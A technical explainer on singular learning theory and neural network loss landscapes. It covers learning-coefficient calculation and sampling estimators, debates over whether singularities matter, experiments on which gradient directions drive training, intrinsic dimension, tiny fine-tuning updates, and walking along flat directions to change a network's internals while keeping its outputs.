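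To calculate λ exactly, one looks for coordinates in which the loss is a single product of powers. Hironaka's 1964 theorem, restated in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), guarantees that such coordinates exist around any zero of an analytic loss. For w₁² + w₂², setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²), and the area element becomes |u| du dv. λ is the smallest value of (q + 1)/k among the coordinates, where k is a coordinate's power in the loss and q is its power in the area element. Here u has k = 2 and q = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The theorem covers analytic functions, so ReLU networks need separate treatment.

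The Hessian's rank still gives a bound. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at any local minimum of an analytic expected loss,

rank H ≤ 2λ

Their proof changes coordinates so that the loss splits into as many squared terms as the rank, plus a remainder in the other coordinates that starts at third order or higher. The squared terms contribute half the rank to λ and the remainder contributes zero or more, so λ is at least half the rank. For an upper bound, the loss rises at most in proportion to the squared distance from the set of minima, so 2λ is at most the number of weights minus the dimension of that set.

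These bounds can be far apart. One example is a network with one input, one output and 128 tanh units, f(x) = Σaᵢ tanh(bᵢx), that learns to output zero. It has 256 weights. The Hessian of the loss is zero at the origin, so the lower bound on 2λ is 0. Setting every aᵢ to zero gives a 128-dimensional set of solutions, so the upper bound is 128. The exact formula in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) gives 2λ = 11.3.

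This number comes from expanding tanh in powers of x. The coefficient of x in the output is Σaᵢbᵢ, the coefficient of x³ is proportional to Σaᵢbᵢ³, and so on. When the bᵢ are small, the higher terms almost vanish whatever the aᵢ are, so only the first few terms impose real constraints. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) counts how many terms fit before their powers of b add up to the number of incoming weights on redundant neurons, which is 128 here. The count starts with the lowest power and includes at most one term per outgoing weight. The first 11 powers (1, 3, 5, ..., 21) add up to 121, and the remaining 7 covers 7/23 of the next term, for a total of 11.3. In general, adding the rank of the Fisher matrix to this count gives an upper bound on 2λ. The bound matches the known exact values with one input but can be too high with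 more.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For most networks nobody can calculate λ, so Lau and colleagues estimate it. They draw random weights w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and then compute

λ̂ = nβ·(E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Here n is the number of training examples, E is the average over the sampled weights, and log is the natural logarithm. The localising term, which contains γ, pulls the samples back towards w*. Without it, they would drift away along the flat directions.

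The estimator follows from the volume law. If L is measured from its value at w* and m is 1, the volume of weights with loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting this by exp(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

For example, if n is 10,000, then log n is 9.21 and nβ is 1,086. If the trained network has a loss of 0.0500 and the sampled weights have an average loss of 0.0592, the estimate is 1,086 × (0.0592 − 0.0500) ≈ 10, which corresponds to 20 effective parameters.

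With the same nβ and no localising term, exact integration over the square gives estimates of 0.50 for w₁², 0.25 for w₁⁴ and 0.39 for w₁²w₂². The last estimate is too low because the volume for w₁²w₂² contains a logarithm. This error shrinks slowly, and the estimate is still only 0.44 at nβ = 1,000,000.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles training with added noise. Each step is

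w ← w − (η/2)·[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

where η is the step size, the noise has variance η in each coordinate, and a small batch of examples supplies the gradient. A step therefore takes about as much computation as a training step. Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which exact coefficients are known, and the estimates agreed closely. For an image classifier, ResNet18, there was no exact value to check against. They advise comparing such estimates only between models that share the same setting.

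### Calibration and bias

The sampler has several settings, and a quadratic loss ½hw² shows how they affect the result. With the localising term, a direction of curvature h contributes

½ · h/(h + γ/(nβ))

to the estimate. It counts fully if h is far above γ/(nβ) and hardly at all if h is far below it. The ratio γ/(nβ) therefore acts as a soft cut-off, like μ in soft projection. With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 1, the cut-off is 0.0009, and a direction with curvature 0.0001 contributes a tenth of what a sharp one does. Because γ measures ordinary distance between weights, rescaling neurons can change the estimate even though it leaves the true coefficient alone.

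The step size η causes errors if it is too large or too small. For the same quadratic, let c = nβh + γ. The sampler's average squared displacement is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηc/4), and the sampler diverges when ηc reaches 4. If η is small, the sampler may stop before it settles, because settling along a direction takes about 2/(ηc) steps.

| Curvature h | Effect at nβ = 1,086, γ = 1, η = 0.0001 |
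|---|---|
| 10 | Contribution 37% too high |
| 0.001 | About 9,600 steps to settle |

A run of a few thousand steps would overcount the sharp direction and undercount the near-null one, because every run starts at w*. The sharpest direction limits the step size, and the flattest directions determine how long the run must be.

Researchers look for a plateau, meaning a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes this search. Its final settings were nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and η = 0.00005, with eight runs of 4,000 steps each and the first 2,500 steps of each run discarded. Under the update rule above, a quadratic direction needs a curvature of at least about a third to settle within 4,000 steps at these settings. A plateau therefore doesn't prove that the sampler has explored the flatter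 directions.

The choice nβ = 30 is also much lower than n/log n for a large dataset. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that samplers behave better at such values, and that Watanabe's theorem allows β to be any fixed multiple of 1/log n. But the theorem concerns the limit of large n. At finite n, changing the multiple changes the tolerance at which we measure degeneracy.

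Using batches introduces further errors. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that with noisy gradients, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. In its tests on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the estimates agreed with those from a slower standard sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) estimates the coefficient from the variance of the sampled losses. Measuring each loss on a small batch inflates this variance. The proposed correction removes the inflation, but not the errors from finite step size or gradient noise. Replacing negative estimates with zero introduces an upward bias.

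A run can also leave the solution it is supposed to measure. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), some runs moved to a different solution with lower loss because the step size was badly chosen. The average loss can then drop below L(w*), which makes the estimate negative. Smaller steps reduce the problem but require longer runs. Plotting the loss at every step shows when a run has moved. A negative estimate is another warning sign, but it can also mean that w* was not a minimum, in which case the function-matching loss is a better choice.

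### Counting at a finite tolerance

The exact coefficient depends only on what happens as ε approaches zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this is the wrong limit for studying trained networks, because two networks that differ only by a little noise should count as the same. They therefore keep ε finite and define

λ(ε) = ε · d(ln V)/dε

which is the slope of ln V against ln ε. The effective parameter count at tolerance ε is 2λ(ε), computed for the function-matching loss. Its coefficient is at least as high as that of the training loss, since keeping every output fixed is a stricter condition than keeping the average loss fixed.

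The loss L = c²w² + w⁴, with one weight and a small c, shows how the count depends on ε. The two terms are equal when c²w² = w⁴, that is, at w = c, where each equals c⁴. Below a loss of about c⁴ the quadratic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^½/c and λ(ε) approaches ½. Well above it the quartic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^¼ and λ(ε) approaches ¼. In between, the region below the tolerance runs from −w to w, where L(w) = ε, and differentiating gives

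λ(ε) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²)

For c = 0.1, the crossover is near a loss of 0.0001.

| w | Tolerance ε = L(w) | λ(ε) | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.00003 | 0.417 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.263 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.251 | 0.50 |

Bushnaq and colleagues also use this example, but their preprint gives the crossover as c^¼. For c = 0.1 that is 0.56, which is thousands of times too high. Their formula for the small-tolerance volume also has c² where it should have c, but this error does not affect the coefficient.

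The sampling estimator makes the same kind of measurement, because its samples have a typical excess loss of λ/(nβ). At nβ = 30 that is about 0.01, so for c = 0.1 the estimate would be near ¼. Detecting the quadratic term would require nβ well above 10,000. An estimate is therefore as hard to interpret without its nβ as a count of flat directions is without its cut-off.

How to choose the tolerance ε remains an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing it on the question being studied. For example, someone who trains several networks on one task from different random starting points could set ε to match the variation between the networks.

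### Reading the order of a dead direction

Sampling gives one number for the whole neighbourhood and does not tell us which directions are responsible. Shirodkar's "dead" directions, whose Fisher curvature falls to zero at a definite rate near an exact fit, offer a way to examine them individually. Suppose a step of length t along such a direction changes the outputs in proportion to t^k. The loss then rises as t^(2k). The derivative of the outputs is proportional to t^(k−1), so the Fisher curvature along the direction is proportional to

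t^(2(k−1))

Plotting it against t on logarithmic axes gives a line of slope 2(k − 1), which determines the order k. On its own, a direction of order k contributes 1/(2k) to λ. An ordinary sharp direction has order 1, so its slope is 0 and it contributes ½.

The structure of the network often predicts the order k. If all the weights into and out of a GELU or ReLU neuron are zero, growing them together changes the output in proportion to t², so k is 2. With a squared ReLU, k is 3. In a linear network of depth L, a path whose weights are all zero has order L.

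Shirodkar's earlier paper shows that the activations and gradients carry the same information. If the weight along the dead direction has size t in each of the L layers, the signal entering layer l has passed through l − 1 of these weights, so the smallest eigenvalue of the K-FAC activation matrix is proportional to t^(2(l−1)). The gradient passes back through the other L − l weights, so the smallest eigenvalue of the gradient matrix is proportional to t^(2(L−l)). Their product is proportional to t^(2(L−1)) at every layer. These scalings assume that the dead direction lies along the same coordinate in every layer and that training moves towards the singular point. Trained networks only partly satisfy these assumptions.

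*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) drops both assumptions and works from a single saved network. It uses the K-FAC matrices to construct a candidate direction, then moves the weights a distance t along it and measures the Fisher curvature at each t. Choosing the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix with the smallest eigenvalues would fail because those belong to exact symmetries. A slightly misaligned candidate also picks up some ordinary curvature, which flattens the line at small t, so the method fits the slope over the range of t where the points lie closest to a straight line.

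In a transformer block with GELU units, the estimated order was 1.95, against a predicted 2. Scanning along a single weight coordinate instead gave 1.26, because the dead direction did not align with any coordinate. The method also recovered order 3 for a dead squared-ReLU neuron and order 5 for a trained linear network of depth five. Some networks had no clear order to measure, because standard optimisers can leave a deep network's dead structure too diffuse. The method also requires the network to already be at the singular point along the chosen direction.

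### Telling a symmetry from a singularity

Along a straight line of exact symmetry, the Fisher curvature stays at the level of numerical error at any distance. LayerNorm, which centres and rescales a layer's activations and then multiplies each by a learned gain, produces such lines. When it has no bias, its outputs divided by their gains always sum to zero. This is a linear dependence of the kind described earlier, so adding a multiple of the inverse gains to any row of the next weight matrix doesn't change the network's output. In a fine-tuned vision transformer, Shirodkar found only LayerNorm and attention-head symmetries. In another vision transformer, trained from scratch with a compressed fully connected block, the method found a dead neuron of the expected order.

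Symmetries that follow a curve are harder to recognise. In the two-weight network fitted to y = x, moving from (1, 1) along the straight line (1, −1) leaves the curve of solutions. With x² averaging 1, the Fisher curvature along that line is t², which looks like order 2, but the direction is tangent to a symmetry and contributes nothing to λ. At the origin of the same network, fitted to zero, the curvature along (1, 1) is also t², and there the singularity is real. Shirodkar uses the size of the Fisher curvature to settle cases where the slope misleads, but here the sizes are identical. Following the symmetry's curve separates the two cases, because in the first the weights (1 + t, 1/(1 + t)) give the same function for every t.

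Orders along individual lines also do not determine λ by themselves. Shirodkar adds the contributions 1/(2k) when directions are independent and takes the smallest when pieces of the solution set cross, using the order k of each piece. For w₁²w₂², the diagonal through the origin has order 2, which suggests a contribution of ¼. But the pieces of the solution set are the two axes, and each has order 1 when approached at right angles away from the origin. Each therefore contributes ½, so the smallest contribution is ½, which is the correct coefficient. Shirodkar recovers known coefficients this way for models whose crossings can be listed exactly. No such list exists for a large network, so the sampler is still needed for the total.

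### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the sampling estimate measures the size of a low-loss region and that this size is useful to know, but he disputes that it measures a singularity. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that almost any small imperfection in the data or architecture removes exact singularities, except those due to symmetry. For example, the loss c²w² + w⁴ has an exact learning coefficient of ¼ when c is zero and ½ for every other c, but a learner with a moderate amount of data could not distinguish a very small c from zero.

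Vaintrob's more detailed argument, in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, assumes an exact singularity and asks how much data is needed to detect it. For the network of 128 tanh units learning zero, he writes the output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are independent for normally distributed inputs. The terms shrink very quickly as their degree rises. With n examples, terms whose squared size is far below 1/n have no noticeable effect, so the estimated learning coefficient cannot exceed about half the number of remaining terms. That number grows only as (log n)². Vaintrob took the exact coefficient to be 64 and concluded that no realistic dataset would be large enough to measure it. His sampling experiment agreed with the predicted growth, though he warns that sampling at such small tolerances is unreliable.

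The figure of 64 was wrong; the formula above gives 5.65. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student working on singular learning theory, pointed out the error in a comment, and Watanabe did so by email. In the replies to *Learning zero*, Vaintrob accepts the correction but maintains that the basic problem remains.

The correction greatly lowers the estimated minimum number of examples for this network. The squared size of the term of degree j falls roughly as exp(−π√j), and only odd degrees occur. A coefficient of 64 requires about 128 terms, and so around 10²¹ to 10²² examples, while a coefficient of 5.65 requires about 12 terms and a few million examples. These estimates ignore constant factors and are only minimums, so a few million examples may not suffice. The requirement still grows with width, as the exponential of a multiple of the width's fourth root. By the same calculation, a network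 with 10,000 hidden units would need around 10¹⁹ examples. The objection is therefore much weaker for Vaintrob's own example than he first claimed, but it remains strong for wide networks of this type.

Gerraty also disputes how far the example generalises. In a two-layer linear network with one input and one output, λ is ½ at any width when the target is zero, so extra width does not raise the amount of data required. He adds that some ReLU networks also have coefficients that do not depend on width. Vaintrob agrees about linear networks, and about activation functions whose power series have few terms.

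Vaintrob gives a separate argument about linear networks that learn a low-rank matrix. Singular learning theory makes a distinctive prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, the strengths of its input-output pairs, are exactly zero. He notes that in trained networks, most singular values of the weight matrices fall off gradually, roughly as a power of their position when sorted from largest to smallest, with an exponent of about −0.3 to −0.5. This leaves no gap that would justify treating the small ones as zero and the large ones as fully visible, and he finds that the theory's approximation fails.

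Watanabe (2026) argues that singularities matter in wide networks. For a tanh network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units learning the zero function, λ is at most about 13,700 when all the weights are trained. If the incoming weights are fixed at random values, the model is regular and λ is 500,000. The result assumes far more examples than hidden units and describes the limit of large n, so it doesn't show how much data is enough. Murfet, who applies the theory to neural networks, acknowledged in the AXRP interview that terms the theory leaves out could prevent its predictions from appearing in real systems.

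One can test part of the disagreement on a given network by repeating the estimate at several values of nβ. If a singularity controls the result, λ̂ should level off as nβ increases, apart from a slow drift when the multiplicity is above one. Vaintrob says it does not level off in the regimes people care about. If so, λ̂ still gives an effective parameter count at each tolerance, but no single value is the network's learning coefficient.

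## Testing which directions training uses

Curvature and learning coefficients describe the landscape around one set of weights, but not which directions the weights follow during training. An influential early answer was that training follows the few sharpest directions.

### The tiny-subspace claim

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. During training they computed the gradient g on the whole training set, along with the k sharpest eigenvectors of the Hessian, where k is the number of classes. They then measured

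‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

where g_top is the projection of g onto the span of those eigenvectors. This fraction started small and soon rose close to 1, both in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the MNIST network, ten directions out of about 90,000 contained nearly the whole gradient. The span of the ten sharpest eigenvectors also changed slowly during training, whereas the span of the next ten changed quickly.

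With learning rate η, the gradient step −ηg changes the loss by −η‖g‖² to first order. If g_top makes up nearly all of g, a step along g_top alone should lower the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

### Training with part of each update

If the inference is right, a network should still learn when each update keeps only its sharp part. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, and also tested removing the sharp part from each update. They recomputed the k sharpest eigenvectors at every step. We call the two methods sharp-only and bulk-only training.

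| Network | Training data | k |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers of width 200 | 5,000 MNIST images | 10 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers of width 32 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 |
| Transformer, 2 layers of width 64 | 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment | 2 |

Each network trained normally until the running average of the sharp part's share of the gradient's length exceeded 95%, or about 90% of its squared length. After the switch to sharp-only training, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slightly. Under bulk-only training, the loss fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD, although each step discarded most of the update.

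The convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy at the switch and the transformer 69%, so they were not close to a minimum. Sharp-only training also failed with cross-entropy loss, in two standard image architectures, and with the Adam optimiser.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) later repeated the test in *BSFA* with a transformer of 2 million weights and got the same result. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the test to training in which several machines each update their own copy of a network and periodically average the copies. Keeping only the sharp part of the averaged update made the loss stall or diverge, while removing that part made little difference.

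### Why most of the gradient does so little

A loss with two weights shows how the sharp part can dominate the gradient without driving progress. Take

L = ½(100x² + 0.01y²)

at the point (0.01, 1). The gradient is (100x, 0.01y) = (1, 0.01), so 99.99% of its squared length lies along x. But each weight contributes 0.005 to the loss of 0.01. The slope along a direction is its curvature times the distance from the minimum, so a tiny displacement along a sharp direction creates a large slope, even though there is little loss to remove.

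Noise can prevent SGD from removing even that half. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and small batches add a random error with standard deviation 1 to the slope along x. A step then moves x to x − 0.01(100x + error) = −0.01·error. So after every step, x is a new random number of typical size 0.01, and the slope along x stays as large as before. Meanwhile, y shrinks by 0.01% per step.

| Average after 10,000 steps | Loss from x | Loss from y | Total |
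|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.005 | 0.0007 | 0.0057 |
| Sharp-only | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Bulk-only | 0.005 | 0.0007 | 0.0057 |
| Full update without noise | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

The example also shows the error in the first-order argument, which leaves out the second-order term. In an average step along x, the first-order term lowers the loss by η·1² = 0.01. The second-order term raises it by ½·100·η²·(1² + 1²) = 0.01, where one 1² comes from the slope and the other from the noise, so the two terms cancel.

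Song and colleagues similarly compare the landscape to a valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently down. Noise keeps pushing the weights up the walls, where the gradient points mostly across the valley. Progress comes from moving along the floor. To test this explanation, they switched a network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise. The fraction of the gradient in sharp directions dropped almost to zero at once, and it jumped to nearly 1 in a run that made the opposite switch. The two methods still followed almost the same path through weight space.

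With a large learning rate, the gradient can align with the sharp directions even without noise. In the example, a learning rate of 0.02 makes x jump between 0.01 and −0.01 indefinitely. Similarly, when networks are trained with large steps, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and the weights oscillate along the sharpest directions. Sharp-only training stalled in this regime too, while bulk-only training continued to lower the loss.

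### What the sharp part contributes

The sharp part does help at the start of training. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) switched a network to sharp-only training after 30 steps, and its loss kept falling until about step 50. Bulk-only training was slower during this phase.

They also trained networks with bulk-only updates from the first step. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 5,000 images, with k = 10. The ranges cover runs that used different numbers of images to estimate the Hessian.

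| Network | Learning rate | SGD | Bulk-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 39.7% | 38.6–39.0% |
| Fully connected | 0.05 | 39.7% | 29.0–38.4% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 40.8% | 29.7–40.0% |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 42.0% | 42.3–42.4% |
| Convolutional | 0.01 | 54.8% | 53.5–53.9% |

Bulk-only training nearly matched SGD at low learning rates but often became unstable at higher ones. Zakarin and Singh attribute the instability to rising curvature. The largest eigenvalues levelled off under SGD but kept rising under bulk-only training. Song and colleagues had earlier found that sharp-only training lowers the largest eigenvalue. The sharp part of the update therefore seems to limit curvature. The two-weight example lacks this effect because its curvatures are constant.

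Zhou and colleagues separated the two roles by scaling each part of the update separately. Multiplying the sharp part by anything from 0.1 to 3 changed how often the loss spiked but hardly changed training speed. Tripling only the bulk part made training much faster, while tripling the whole update made training diverge. They then halved the sharp part and quadrupled the bulk part, and an image classifier reached its usual test accuracy in 50 passes through the data instead of 200. A version that needs less computation, because it estimates the sharp directions from recent updates, roughly doubled training speed for language models with 72 million and 134 million weights.

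The same effect may explain some of Adam's speed. Song and colleagues calculated the learning rate that plain gradient descent would need to match Adam's progress along each part of the gradient. In their transformer, this rate averaged 2.66 for the bulk part and 0.0004 for the sharp part.

These experiments don't show that training moves along null directions. "Bulk" here means every direction outside the top k, and many of these may still be sharp. In Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, removing the ten sharpest directions would leave about 890 distinctly sharp ones. The gradient also has no component along a direction that comes from an exact symmetry of the loss.

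### A different bulk, in which training fails

In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024), training fails when confined to a subspace called the "bulk". Belrose and Scherlis define the bulk differently from the earlier work, so their result need not contradict the earlier ones.

"Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian" trains a network with 4,810 weights on small images of digits and computes the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. This matrix, the training Jacobian, describes how a small change to the initial weights affects the final weights. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks such changes. About 3,000 of them are very close to 1, and the corresponding directions are nearly the same before and after training, so a small change along one of these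 directions survives training almost intact. The paper calls these directions the bulk. Training magnifies changes along several hundred other directions, called chaotic, and shrinks them along several hundred more, called stable.

When Belrose and Scherlis confined training to the directions with singular values closest to 1, the network learned almost nothing until they allowed about 4,000 dimensions, well beyond the roughly 3,000 that make up the bulk. Training was effective with only about 300 stable dimensions or 1,000 chaotic ones.

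Adding a third weight, z, to the example shows why the results are compatible. The loss does not depend on z, and training runs for 10,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Weight | Curvature | Factor applied to an initial change | In the Hessian's bulk (k = 1) | In the training Jacobian's bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 0 | No | No |
| y | 0.01 | 0.37 | Yes | No |
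| z | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Song and colleagues' bulk-only training can still lower the loss because it can change y, whereas training confined to the bulk of the training Jacobian cannot, because it can change only z.

After only 100 steps, the factor for y would be 0.99, so y would look like part of the training Jacobian's bulk. The number of directions in the bulk therefore also depends on training time, much as the number of near-null directions depends on the cut-off.

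The training Jacobian's bulk seems to come mainly from the input data. It was similar across random starting points and even with shuffled training labels, but it almost disappeared when random noise replaced the images. Moving the trained weights along the bulk barely changed predictions on test digits, but changed them on noise and on digits with inverted colours. Most of these directions are therefore flat on data like the training set, but not on all inputs.

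### Training in a random subspace

We can also choose a subspace without knowing anything about the network's curvature or training history. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Az

where θ₀ is the random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and z contains the only d numbers that training can change. They increase d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of a normally trained one. The value of d at that point is the intrinsic dimension.

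In their simplest example there are 1,000 weights. The first 100 must sum to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on, which gives ten constraints. Substituting θ₀ + Az for the weights turns these into ten linear equations in the d entries of z. For a random A, the equations almost never have a solution if d is less than ten, and almost always have one if d is ten or more. Similarly, in three-dimensional space a random line almost always meets a given plane, which imposes one constraint, but almost never meets a given line, which imposes two. The d needed therefore equals the number of independent constraints, however many weights there are. A network's solution set is curved, so this count is only a guide.

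| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |

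Memorising random labels requires far more dimensions than learning real ones, because each random label is a separate constraint. Network size has much less effect on the intrinsic dimension. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every additional weight added a redundant direction.

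The number of constraints also depends on how low the loss has to be. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, analyse a quadratic loss with curvatures hᵢ, a starting point at distance R from the minimum, and a target loss ε. Their approximate upper bound on the dimensions needed can be rearranged as

Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + 2ε/R²)

This is another soft cut-off, at a curvature of 2ε/R². Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, 100 directions of curvature 1, R = 10 and ε = 0.0005. The bound is 100 if the other 9,900 directions are exactly flat, but about 9,100 if each has a curvature of 0.0001. Near-null directions can therefore act as constraints when the target is strict.

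The formula also implies that starting closer to the solution reduces the number of dimensions needed. Larsen and colleagues confirmed this by training networks normally for a few steps before restricting them to a random subspace.

They needed far fewer dimensions, between 20 and 60, to reach full accuracy when they chose the subspace from the main directions of a completed training run. The ten sharpest Hessian directions fail because they omit the slow directions that the training path follows, like y in the example. A random subspace includes a small component of every direction, but training in it may be slow. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks that solve physical equations reached their usual loss with only ten random dimensions, but took longer.

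### Fine-tuning with a few numbers

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has many abilities, so it may need very few dimensions. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tests how few with a method called TinyLoRA. TinyLoRA changes each weight matrix only by a combination of fixed random patterns within that matrix's two strongest singular directions. Matrices can share trainable coefficients, so the whole update can have as few as one.

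Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, were trained to solve school mathematics problems. One was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, and the other with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given solutions.

| Numbers trained | Accuracy with reinforcement learning | Accuracy with supervised fine-tuning |
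|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

On a set of six mathematics tests that includes harder problems, training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from training all the weights, and training 196 gave 87%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees about performance on new problems, because an update with few numbers has a short description.

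The gap between the two training methods fits the idea of counting constraints. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs larger updates because it must reproduce every word of a solution, including details that don't matter, whereas the reward depends only on the answer.

The 13 numbers are unlikely to contain the ability to do mathematics. Morris and colleagues propose that the knowledge is already in the model and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. The result therefore measures how small a change can bring out an existing ability, and only for mathematics. The count of 13 is also not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' intrinsic dimension, because TinyLoRA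 uses singular directions of the trained weights instead of a fully random subspace.

Comparisons between subspaces of different sizes also have to account for the learning rate. Adam moves each trainable parameter by about the same amount per step, so in TinyLoRA the step length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. At the same learning rate, steps are about 100 times longer with 10,000 parameters than with one. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) therefore sets the learning rate so that steps have equal length, whereas Morris and colleagues tried several learning rates at each size and kept the best.

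## Changing a network's internals while keeping its outputs

Huang and colleagues' method, Hessian Null Space Continuation (HNC), follows flat directions away from a trained network to see how much its internals can change while its outputs stay almost fixed.

### How the method works

Because the surface of equivalent weights is curved, HNC takes short steps and corrects each one:

1. Find the near-null directions of the function-matching loss at the current weights, and take a short step within them.
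2. Take a few gradient steps on the function-matching loss to bring the outputs back towards the original ones.
3. If the loss is still above a set ceiling, undo the move, shorten the next step and recompute the near-null directions. Otherwise keep the new weights and continue, recomputing the directions regularly.

In the two-weight network, a flat step of 0.1 leads from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9), where the product of the weights is 0.99 instead of 1. The gradient there is (−0.009, −0.011). One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives (1.1045, 0.9055), whose product is 1.0001. The next flat step starts from this point and goes in a slightly different direction.

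The walk can follow random flat directions or move toward a chosen goal. For the latter, one takes the gradient of any differentiable quantity, such as the difference between the new and original activations, and applies the soft projection described earlier to it.

Both the projection and the short steps matter. When Huang and colleagues steered a small network without the projection, its function broke down within a few dozen steps despite the corrections. In a test with large steps, twelve corrections per step reduced the final task loss only from 6.6 to 3.6 times its starting value. They also compared HNC with ordinary training that penalized similarity to the original network. At every level of task loss, the network produced by HNC differed more from the original.

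### Memory without fixed points

The recurrent memory networks described earlier show most clearly what can change. They store the last nonzero signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels, so there are eight possible memories. In the original networks, each memory is a stable fixed point, a hidden state that stays the same when there is no input.

A random walk through the flat directions eliminated the eight fixed points. The hidden state kept moving without input but stayed within one of eight separate regions. Most of this movement was in the null space of the output weights, so the outputs held steady. Steered walks changed the number of fixed points in other ways. All these networks solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy.

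This is a real change of mechanism, because describing the same hidden states in different coordinates could move or stretch the fixed points but not remove them.

The steered networks behaved differently from the original outside the conditions of the task. One recovered less well when its hidden state was disturbed, and another lost its memories during long pauses. After 8,000 more steps of SGD, the steered networks were no closer to the original. They are stable solutions that training from a random start does not usually find.

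### A vision transformer and the CKA score

For larger networks, Huang and colleagues measure internal change with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. One runs the same inputs through two networks and records a layer of each as a matrix, X or Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean,

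CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if both layers give the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. Rotating a layer's activations or scaling them all equally does not affect it.

The main test used the 22-million-weight image classifier, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs. HNC held the classifier's 1,000 class scores nearly fixed on 512 photographs of places while it lowered the highest CKA between any of 13 layers in the changed network and any of 13 layers in the original.

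The weights changed by only 1.3% of their length, and ImageNet top-1 accuracy fell by less than 1%. Yet the highest CKA fell below that of every other trained vision model in the comparison, and below that of an untrained network. Random noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98, so general damage does not explain the drop in CKA.

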